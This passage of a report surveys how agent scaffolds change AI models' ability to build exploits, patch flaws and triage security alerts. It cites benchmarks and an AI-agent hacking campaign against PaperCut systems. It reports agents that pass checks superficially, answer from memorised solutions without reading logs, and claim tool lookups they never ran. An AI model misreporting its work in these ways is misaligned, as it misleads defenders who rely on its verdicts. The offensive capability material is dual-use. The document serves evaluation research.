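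Neither experiment compared a simple scaffold with a richer one, so scaffolds may still matter for strong models. But the experiments do show that some difficult exploits no longer require an elaborate scaffold. Xiao and colleagues think such exploits had probably been possible for a while for someone with enough time and "a good enough harness". If so, stronger models are replacing work that once required a skilled scaffold designer, which would help attackers who lack that skill.

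A better scaffold is most likely to change the result where a model narrowly fails. Opus 4.8 came close to a Windows exploit in several attempts but couldn't combine the parts into a working one, and GLM-5.3's failure on Chrome may be a similar case. Repeating those runs in a better scaffold, and giving the same models a patching task in both the old and new scaffolds, would show whether attackers still gain from scaffolding at this level and whether defenders gain as much.

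GLM-5.3 itself may not be far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. In Anthropic's tests, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it can build complete exploits on its own, and noted that defenders can use the same capabilities.

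### Use in real attacks

The best-documented case is a campaign against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, tracked it by watching the attacker's own servers. PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, a probably Russian-speaking attacker downloaded the advisory and copies of the program from before and after the fix. The attacker had broken into a real organisation just under four hours after setting up an empty workspace.

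Hundreds of AI agents then carried out the campaign. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The case shows that attackers can combine one company's scaffold with another company's model. It isn't evidence about small or cheap models, because GreyNoise's summary doesn't give the model's version, size or price.

The agents compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. When the full campaign began, they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrative control of the wider network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, about 3%. This is partly because the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in, so the figure isn't a success rate.

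It is also impossible to say how far the attacker would have got with a plainer scaffold or no AI at all, because they had a large collection of existing hacking tools, had been attacking other products since at least July, and gave the agents directions along the way. Codex is a general coding product, and on BountyBench such products helped much more with patching than with exploitation. But that result evidently doesn't mean they are of little use to attackers. Running the same attack against hundreds of targets takes a lot of ordinary programming, which BountyBench doesn't test.

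Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who mainly used a DeepSeek model in a scaffold called Hermes Agent. The agent looked for vulnerable systems and tried exploits it had downloaded from the internet, so the attacker got some use from it without needing it to write exploits.

There is less evidence of harm from the strongest open-weight models. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack as of 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. GreyNoise could name the DeepSeek model only because it could see the attacker's side.

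A related worry is that agents will let beginners carry out attacks that used to require experts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) concludes from its own tests that agents are already capable enough for this. That is uplift in the other sense, the gain to a person from having an agent, so it can't be compared with CyberEvolver's 13.6 points. Ament and colleagues designed the Firefox experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, so it bears on the same question. But specialists built the model's working environment, which a beginner might have struggled to do.

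### What to check in an exploit result

The results above come from very different tests. To compare them, an assessor should check whether the agent already knew about the flaw, whether the attack worked from start to finish, and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

| Source | What the agent started with | What counted as success | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A puzzle and its files | Recovering the hidden string | No |
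| Fan and colleagues | A target, with a description of the flaw in one set of tasks | Recovering the string or completing the attack | No |
| Ament and colleagues | The browser and its public fixes | Stealing a file through the complete browser | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | The fix, then an input that crashes the program | Reading a protected file through one part of the browser | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | The fix and Microsoft's advisory | Full control of a machine, starting from an ordinary account | No |
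| GreyNoise | The advisory and both versions of the program | Access to real organisations | Yes, at some targets |

CyberEvolver shows how much a description of the flaw can help a model exploit it. On 40 real vulnerabilities, the fixed scaffold solved an average of 16.9% of tasks without a description and 30.6% with one. Revising the scaffold helped about as much as providing the description, raising the success rate without one to the same 30.6%. That was a gain of 13.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the model already had a description. An evaluator who always describes the flaw might therefore underrate how much a scaffold helps an attacker who has to find it, although with 40 tasks per model these differences are only a few tasks each. The same caution applies to ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 came third among the models Z.ai tested. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for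 testing AI models, ExploitBench measures whether a model can build a complete exploit once it has the vulnerability.

An exploit can succeed in a test but fail in a real attack if the test leaves out obstacles that the attacker would face. Xiao and colleagues tested one part of Firefox by itself to make the results easier to verify. In one of Epoch AI's runs on the complete browser, GLM-5.3 gained access to the browser's memory, but other protections still kept it from the file, so it had to add several more stages. The eight Firefox exploits from Mythos Preview would not necessarily have worked against a user's browser. The Windows exploits also require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Even with a complete exploit, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

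None of the controlled tests in the table included an active defender. This probably favours the attacker, and it may favour some kinds of elicitation more than others. Wei and colleagues point out that an agent working on a private copy can start again after every failure, while a live system may lock the account or block the attacker's address. Against such a system, repeated attempts are much less useful, and improvements made before the attack matter more. In the PaperCut campaign, Cloudflare's firewall stopped at least one attack.

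RAND recommends that evaluators include active defenders, partly because contest puzzles may soon be too easy to distinguish between models. In its tests, one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. An evaluator comparing two scaffolds therefore needs to restore the target between runs, or the second scaffold may get credit for the first one's work.

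## Writing patches

A patch is harder to check than an exploit. An attacker can tell that an exploit works because it gets the data, but a test of a patch can show only that one attack has stopped working, not that all of them have. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, a programming language behind many websites. PHP's function for listing the values between two endpoints crashed on some combinations of endpoints because a faulty check treated both as text when only one was.

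The maintainers corrected the check. Another possible patch leaves the check unchanged and adds a guard just before the crash, which returns an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests PHP had at the time. But when one endpoint is a number and the other is a number written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", PHP should convert the text and return a list of numbers. The maintainers' patch still does this, while the guarded version returns an error, which would break any program that relies on the conversion. The guarded version fails only a test that the maintainers wrote along with their fix.

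A correct patch therefore has to do more than stop the attack in the bug report:

- It has to close every route to the flaw. If a file server lets outsiders read files beyond the shared folder, the patch must repair every part of the program that builds a file path from a user's request.
- It has to keep the software working. A file server that refuses all downloads is safe but useless.
- It has to remove the cause. The PHP guard leaves the faulty check in place, and a guard at one point in a program often leaves the same mistake exposed somewhere else.

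Agents often meet one of these requirements and miss another. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers flaws in programs that act on a language model's output, reports that on average 72.3% of the generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) analysed 810 failed attempts to patch flaws that let users reach things they shouldn't. Of the patches that kept the software working but didn't stop the attack, 46% covered too little, for example by protecting one route to the data and not another. Only 9% of the patches that stopped the attack but broke the software had this problem.

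### Finding and repairing flaws without hints

Unlike many patching benchmarks, CWE-bench (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, November 2026) doesn't give the agent a crash log or a bug report. Each of its 250 tasks is a real open-source project with new vulnerabilities added. The agent receives the code and a description of who might attack the system, but isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, where it is or how many places need repair. It has an hour and no internet access. The tasks span eight programming languages and 185 types of weakness, including faulty logins and permissions as well as memory errors.

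The score for an attempt is R = S × F. S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits prepared for that task, and F is 1 if the software's functionality tests still pass. Otherwise, each is 0. A patch that blocks every exploit by disabling a feature therefore scores 0. The checks also reject the published fix for the project's original flaw, so an agent gains nothing by remembering it.

Eleven models made four attempts at each task. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

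| Model | Scaffold | Successful attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | $2.73 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | $3.70 | $5.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | $2.97 | $5.43 |
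| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | $0.58 | $1.38 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within 10 points of Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the price. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that repair is now cheap enough to run routinely. That is true of model costs, but engineers also have to review the patches. To get 100 correct patches, a team would have to review about 149 from Opus 5.5 or 174 from DeepSeek. DeepSeek would save about $269 in model costs but leave 25 more patches to review. Opus 5.5 is therefore cheaper overall if reviewing a patch costs more than about $11, which is only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

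CWE-bench ran each model in only one scaffold, so it can't show how much of any score is due to the scaffold. Opus 5.5 might lead because it is the better model, because Claude Code is the better scaffold, or because the two work well together. The top four agents are only three points apart, a smaller gap than Liu and Han found between scaffolds running the same model. Separating the effects of model and scaffold would require running at least some of the models in a second scaffold.

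The comparison is fairer among the eight models that ran in OpenCode, whose success rates ranged from 42.0% to 66.1%. GLM 5.3 had the lowest, although it had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. A model that builds exploits well evidently doesn't always write patches well, though the two tests compared GLM 5.3 with different models.

An agent can also fail a CWE-bench task because it never found the flaw, so the scores understate how well these models patch a flaw that someone has already reported. Among the leading agents, Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks in at least one attempt, and Muse Wonder or Gemini 4 Argon solved another 28. A scaffold that combined several models might therefore repair more flaws than any one of them, if it could identify the correct patch.

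DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheap but not small, and the evidence on small models is less encouraging. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) gave models insecure code with a plain instruction to fix it, and the larger models fixed it more reliably. In 16% of all repairs, the model removed the insecure code but didn't add the protection that should have replaced it. An automatic check could catch many of these incomplete repairs and return them to the model, so a scaffold might help small models, but the experiment didn't include one.

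### What stricter checks do to the scores

Patch scores have risen quickly. According to Meta (2025), one of Google's early systems fixed 15% of a set of crashes found by fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. In 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the patching tasks in a 300-task version of SEC-bench. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained the second figure in *PatchBench*, then investigated how many of those passes were real fixes.

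About a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the original developers' published fix, so the models had probably memorised some of those fixes. Many other patches addressed the symptom rather than the underlying bug. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions named in the crash report, but 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed one of the named functions.

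One such flaw was in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The program crashed while running a script, but the flaw was in the part that had translated the script beforehand. The agent added a check at the point of the crash. Other functions could still crash in the same way, and some harmless scripts would now silently produce wrong results.

PatchBench has 213 tasks in C and C++, all with a proper fix that lies outside the functions in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and altered the surrounding code, so a memorised fix no longer fits. They test each patch against further crashing inputs, then compare the program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. The three best agents did much worse as the checks became stricter:

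| What the patch had to do | Tasks passed by the three best agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original crash | Over 97% |
| Stop related crashes too | 75% to 82% |
| Also preserve the program's intended behaviour | About half |

Testing only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83, averaged over all 11 agents. The SEC-bench gains reported in earlier sections may be inflated in the same way, because SEC-bench tests only whether the program compiles and the crash is gone. Moving from Aider to SWE-agent raised patching on that benchmark by 14 or 15 points. If 1.83 applied equally to both scaffolds, the true gain would be about 8 points, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini is less than the gain in proofs of concept. The real correction is probably smaller, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws prone to superficial fixes. Stanford CRFM's BountyBench results, in which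 patching gained far more than exploitation, should also be less inflated, because BountyBench checks that the software still works.

Memorisation could also distort measurements of uplift. Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands all produced a higher proportion of apparently memorised patches than the underlying models did alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that a scaffold supplies better context, which helps the model recall the published fix. Such recall would count as uplift on a benchmark of old flaws, but it would not help a maintainer fix a new one.

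PatchBench also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two scaffolds. It solved 59.2% of the 213 tasks in Codex and 58.2% in OpenHands, a difference of two tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E, switching from OpenHands to Claude Code had added 8.5 points to patching. A stronger model may depend less on its scaffold, or much of the earlier gain might have disappeared under a stricter check. A sample of this size could also hide a real difference of several points. Both scaffolds are full coding agents, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would do with a minimal one.

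Larger budgets didn't help agents solve the hard tasks either. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent, and performance levelled off well before the agents had used five times the normal budget. Removing the spending cap on CyberGym-E2E had also done little to improve patching.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Shen and colleagues also tested specialised scaffolds built by the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest, which ended in 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers used 63 hand-written vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, to prevent models from recalling known fixes.

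The contest systems did not beat the best general-purpose coding agent on PatchBench, which solved 59% of the tasks. A maintainer in 2026 could therefore get results at least as good from an ordinary coding product, without setting up a contest system. A specialised scaffold might still add something, depending on which model each system ran.

The contest systems also had trouble recognising bad patches. Shen and colleagues cite research in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Claude Code and the contestant Team Atlanta were wrong after passing every automatic check. Some teams tested their patches against at most one crashing input, and even the most thorough did not compare the repaired program's results on harmless inputs with a correct version's.

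### Six difficult flaws

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a study with much worse results, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (FLAWED). Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

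The models wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the problem freely. Each of these three modes used nine prompts with 20 attempts per prompt, which makes 540 patches for each model on each flaw, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of the study, divides the remaining patches as follows:

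| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the software behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, created a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Comparing the three modes directly tests what scaffolding adds to patching, since the model and the flaw stay the same while the way of working changes. However, the company's summary pools all three, so its headline rates don't show whether the validator or the freedom to explore helped.

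The prompts had a clearer effect. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that models fixed the flaw in 50.4% of attempts without guidance, 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. More detailed prompts raised the rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, which removed about half of the failures. These rates are higher than the 26% because they evidently include fixes that changed other behaviour. Even with correct guidance, models produced a clean fix only 31% of the time. Good information seems to help models fix the flaw much more than it helps them avoid changing other behaviour.

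Underhill notes that models often followed bad guidance even when their own tests contradicted it. If a scaffold has one agent diagnose the flaw and another repair it, the repairing agent could follow a wrong diagnosis in the same way, so it needs permission to reject the diagnosis.

### Why the results were so poor

Much of the gap between 26% and the usual benchmark scores comes from different definitions of success. Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a review in which the security company Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. That is close to the rate crash-only benchmarks report, but Trail of Bits calls it far too generous as a measure of repair.

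The choice of flaws lowered the scores further. The flaws were all difficult, so 1Password's results are weak evidence of how well models patch the many vulnerabilities that need a change to only a line or two. They were also new, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the fixes. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet gives this reason for choosing new flaws.

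Other choices made the task artificially hard. Some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, according to the Trail of Bits review, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings rather than the highest. A developer might well pass on a wrong diagnosis by accident, but an average across all the prompts depends on how many bad ones the researchers included. 1Password now acknowledges that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do. Trail of Bits isn't a neutral critic, since it was OpenAI's partner in a patching initiative whose work FLAWED criticised.

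The grading is the weakest part of the study. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, both their own and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, cites some useful figures from the paper. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a particular error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. The graders had received the maintainers' first fix as the reference answer, and that fix contained the same error.

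Mistakes like this would make the 26% too high, but the misleading prompts make it too low as an estimate of what the models can do, so the true figure could be higher or lower. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists further problems, including arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research. There is also no human success rate for comparison, and the Linux case suggests that people wouldn't always succeed.

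FLAWED still offers useful examples of fixes that look right. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that runs any expression it receives. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input, which stops the known attack but might not stop one written differently. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version.

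Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for flaws this complex, checking a patch properly takes about as much understanding as writing one. If they are right, a scaffold that only generates more patches saves a maintainer little work. In its response to the study, Anthropic agreed that generating patches has outpaced verifying them, and recommended checks that run the software rather than only read the code, with experts as the final reviewers. By that reasoning, the most valuable scaffold for defenders would test patches well.

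### What to check in a patch score

Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests questions for buyers of patching tools about tests, access to the answer, instructions and errors. A reviewer of a published score can use the same questions and add two about the graders and the scaffold:

- **Which tests did the patch have to pass?** Stopping one crash is the minimum. Le and colleagues rebuild the program, run the crashing input ten times because some flaws don't appear on every run, and then run both the old tests and the ones the maintainers added with their fix.
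- **Could the agent find the official fix?** With web search on, one agent in their study fetched it within its first four actions. The project's history and the model's training data are the other usual leaks.
- **What did the agent know at the start?** A crash log, a correct diagnosis or instructions for building the software can each raise the score. A reviewer should ask whether the maintainer who will use the tool would have the same information.
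- **How did the evaluators count errors and refusals?** Le and colleagues traced some stalled commands to an undocumented check inside Claude Code, a delay that is easy to mistake for a weakness in the model. They also saw a correct patch fail because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers'. CWE-bench counts refusals as failures, so a model's safeguards can lower its score without affecting its skill.
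- **Who or what graded the patches?** If a model did, the reviewer needs to know how often it agreed with experts and which kinds of mistake it missed.
- **Did the same model run in more than one scaffold?** If it didn't, the score can't support a claim about uplift.

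## Triaging alerts and investigating incidents

Defenders rarely patch every flaw before someone exploits it, so they also watch their systems for signs of a break-in. In a security operations centre, analysts triage the alerts that automatic detectors raise and investigate those that might be real. Most alerts are false alarms, as in code scanning. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes security teams that respond slowly and miss attacks because false alarms overwhelm them.

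Suppose an alert flags a sign-in to an accountant's account from a new country at three in the morning. An analyst might check the sign-in records for earlier visits to that country, the email logs for a recent phishing message and the laptop's logs for unfamiliar programs. These sources may identify the same person in different ways, and the real explanation may be a holiday that none of them records. Dismissing a real break-in gives the attacker more time to reach other machines, while escalating a harmless sign-in wastes hours of colleagues' time and may lock the accountant out of the payroll system.

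### Prompts and retries on ExCyTIn-Bench

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Microsoft and university researchers, provides the most direct evidence on elicitation for this work. The researchers simulated eight known attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. In each of the 589 test questions, the agent gets a description of one alert and must find a fact connected with another, such as the identifier of a compromised account. To do this, it has to work out how the tables are related and write database queries. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains an intermediate finding, so the average score can be higher than the share of correct answers.

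With a basic prompt and up to 25 steps, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 0.085 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.182. GPT-4o scored 0.293. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the 2026 version of the paper, at 0.606.

Wu and colleagues then tried several kinds of elicitation on three OpenAI models of undisclosed size, with up to 15 steps per attempt:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
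| Basic prompt | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Advice to use the alert tables as a guide | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Three worked examples | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Rules and similar examples from practice questions | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Worked examples, best of up to three attempts | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |
| The same, with self-criticism after each failure | 0.563 | 0.452 | 0.414 |

A short piece of advice nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's score but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. With the advice, GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o with the basic prompt, at about a twenty-fourth of the cost. But weaker models didn't always gain more. o3-mini also started below GPT-4o but gained only 0.046 from the rules and examples, compared with 0.130 for GPT-4o and 0.146 for GPT-4o-mini. Smaller models benefited less than larger ones from extra steps.

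Some of the gain from examples may not carry over to a new attack, because the practice questions come from the same eight incidents as the test questions. Wu and colleagues chose a split with little overlap between the two sets, but an example could still reveal something useful about the incident.

The gains from retrying are harder to reproduce in practice. The scaffold used the benchmark's scores to decide when to try again and which attempt to keep, and an analyst investigating a live incident has no such scores.

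The choice of data affected scores more than any single-attempt prompt did. When Wu and colleagues removed the raw logs and left only the alert tables, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.260 to 0.459. This gain overstates the benefit of narrowing the search, because they wrote the questions from the alert tables. When they removed the alerts instead, the score fell to 0.213. Working without alerts is closer to facing a new attack that existing detectors miss, and the lower score suggests that agents still depend heavily on those detectors.

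The newest models ran only with the basic prompt, so nobody knows how much these methods would improve Claude Opus 4.5's performance. The benchmark also barely tests triage, because every question concerns a real attack rather than a false alarm.

### Do reasoning models gain as much as in coding?

In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) looked at another form of elicitation, letting a model reason at length before it answers. Their benchmark, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about logs of malicious programs running in a test environment and 588 about written reports on attackers. The questions are multiple choice, and a model has to select every correct option and no others. Models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right and 43% to 53% of the questions about reports. Random guessing would score below 2% on both.

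On CyberSOCEval, reasoning models did not show the large advantage they have in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained them to reason about security. But they compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so they didn't measure how much reasoning helps. The models also had no way to look anything up. On ExCyTIn-Bench, where agents could run queries and follow up on the results, the reasoning model o3 scored 0.456 and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same company, scored 0.338. Reasoning may help more when a model can test its ideas, though these two models differ in other ways. CyberSOCEval's finding predates GPT-5 and Claude 4, so it may no longer hold.

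Models did score 5 to 10 points higher on the written reports when they received extracted text instead of images of the pages, a simpler change that a scaffold can easily make. Shortening the malware logs had little effect on scores, which is useful for models with small context windows, though the shortened logs still took up about 32,000 tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware questions because its models had trained on no more than 8,000 tokens at a time.

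SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises the benchmark for turning defenders' tasks into exams. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model knows when to act. They hope to add a triage test, but expect it will be hard to define the right priorities and to give a model a realistic picture of a particular business.

### Telling real attacks from harmless activity

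Anand and colleagues do test triage. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 51 recordings of activity on Windows and Linux computers, some of attacks and some of harmless work. Five of the harmless ones had triggered false alarms in an existing detector. On the recordings from a large public dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks in the triage task, but they differed greatly in how often they flagged sections of harmless logs:

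| Model | Harmless sections flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 of 145 (80%) |

OpenAI's and Google's smaller models did as well as their larger ones here. But on the researchers' own recordings, GPT-5 mini caught only two of five attacks, while GPT-5 caught all five. The Gemini models' perfect detection rate means little, because a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any section of the recording, and both Gemini models flagged almost everything.

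A scaffold can also change how the logs look to the model. Anand and colleagues converted raw logs into a compact list of which program did what to which file or connection. One five-minute recording shrank from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. They tested both formats on the same ten recordings in a task that involved finding persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker get back into a system later:

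| Model | F1 with raw logs | F1 with compact logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The compact format helped four models and badly hurt the fifth, which missed one mechanism and raised eight false alarms. Only five of the recordings contain an attack, so one or two answers can change a score considerably. Revised prompts with multi-step reasoning instructions and more precise definitions also helped some models and hurt others. A security team that switches models would need to test its scaffold again.

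### Results from security companies

Elastic, which makes security software, reports a larger gain from its own operations centre, where the share of AI verdicts that matched the analysts' conclusions rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The original agents received little more than the current alert. The new scaffold adds engineers' instructions for that type of alert, information about the employee and the outcomes of similar cases from the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in those cases, another investigates and a third writes the summary.

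This was a before-and-after comparison in a working team, so other changes may have contributed. Analysts can also close a case with one click if they agree with the AI, which might make them more likely to accept its verdict. Overall accuracy can also hide missed attacks. Elastic gives the example of a detection rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false alarms. An agent that called all 50 alerts false would be right 96% of the time but miss both real attacks.

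Graphistry, a company that sells an investigation tool called Louie.ai, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, more than any other open-weight model and as many as some commercial set-ups. Claude Opus solved 35 when run in Louie.ai. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience.

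The seven-task difference could be due to the model, the scaffold or chance. GLM-5.2 is also far too large to run on a laptop, so its score isn't evidence of how well small models would do.

Graphistry's founder, Meyerovich, describes much larger gains on Boss of the SOC, a contest in which players investigate recorded attacks. Changes to the model, scaffold, prompts and access to the logs took agents from barely passing to over 96%. *Breaking BOTS* (2026), a summary of one of Meyerovich's talks, gives a score of 56% for Claude Opus 4.5 without special prompting. An agent that investigated the whole incident before seeing any questions scored 100%. But Meyerovich also found that agents sometimes answered correctly without opening the logs, possibly because they remembered published solutions.

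Meyerovich also explains why long investigations are hard to automate. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, it completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its investigations. At 90% per step, it would complete about 35%. This assumes the steps are independent and one mistake makes the whole investigation fail, but agents on ExCyTIn-Bench could often correct a failed query. Still, a scaffold that makes each step somewhat more reliable could greatly increase how many investigations an agent completes.

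### What a scaffold can and cannot supply

A scaffold can give an agent logs, tools for searching them and records of past cases. It can also check whether the agent used those tools. One danger described in Elastic's account of how it tests models is that a model declares a malicious program clean after describing a lookup it never ran. A scaffold that records every tool call could reject that verdict.

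Local knowledge is harder to add. Elastic could supply some of it because its engineers had written instructions for individual alerts and its personnel system showed who had recently joined or was about to leave. An organisation without such records would have to create them first. Even a well-documented organisation will have gaps. For example, an administrator might run an unusual script at the end of every quarter without telling the security team.

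There may be no record of what actually happened. If an analyst wrongly closes a case as a false alarm, the mistake may go unnoticed until the attacker does visible damage. Elastic instructs its agents to treat analysts' conclusions as true. If analysts have repeatedly dismissed the same kind of attack, agents with access to those cases could become more likely to dismiss it too.

### How little evidence there is

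There is far less evidence on scaffolds for triage and investigation than on scaffolds for exploits. Even GLM-5.2 has been tested more for attack than for defence. CAISI, the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular (in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*) evaluated its offensive skills, while Graphistry tested it on investigations.

One small student experiment trained an attacker and a defender against each other, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Both agents worked on the same network of four vulnerable machines and received rewards for useful actions. Training raised the defender's rate of valid commands from 51% to 76%. It also raised the share of episodes in which the attacker stole login details from 5% to 71%.

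These figures don't show that training helped the attacker more. The defender's figure counts commands that ran properly, which may do nothing to protect a network, while the attacker's counts successful thefts. The students also ran each set-up only once. Their defender repaired insecure settings rather than triaging alerts, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant to a security operations centre.

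Newer benchmarks cover more of the defender's work. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues) tests whether agents can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. *SIR-Bench* has 794 incident-response cases and checks whether an agent finds new evidence or merely repeats the alert. Running the same model in several scaffolds on these benchmarks would help show how much scaffolding helps defenders.

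Anand and colleagues attribute the shortage of tests to a lack of varied, well-labelled data and to how open-ended real investigations are, so the shortage doesn't mean that scaffolds add little here. The gains on ExCyTIn-Bench and at Elastic suggest that the uplift for defenders can be large, but neither result shows how it compares with the uplift for an attacker using the same model.

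## Checking results: why extra attempts help the two sides differently

The retries that raised scores on ExCyTIn-Bench relied on an answer key, which an analyst in a real investigation doesn't have. An attacker can often tell whether an attempt worked, because a working exploit delivers what it was meant to steal. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" for this reason. Defenders can't confirm a patch as easily, because it may pass a test and still be wrong.

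The main proposed reason why scaffolds might help attackers more has to do with checking results. Many scaffolds try something, check the result and try again, so they should help most on tasks where checks are easy and reliable. Wei and colleagues, who improved an agent's performance on contest puzzles, add that attackers have a financial reason to pay for many attempts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can also tolerate a low success rate, because attempts are cheap and a few successes pay for the failures.

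The behavior of the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge roughly fits this argument. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven teams submitted crashing inputs as soon as they had them, but put their patches through several checks first. The scoring rules encouraged this, since duplicate crashing inputs carried no accuracy penalty. Checks on crashing inputs could also fail. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs of it.

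### What a reliable check adds

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. With a perfect check, the chance of finding a correct result in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 20%, that chance is 89% for ten attempts. Without a check, someone has to pick one of the ten results at random, and the chance of picking a correct one is still 20%.

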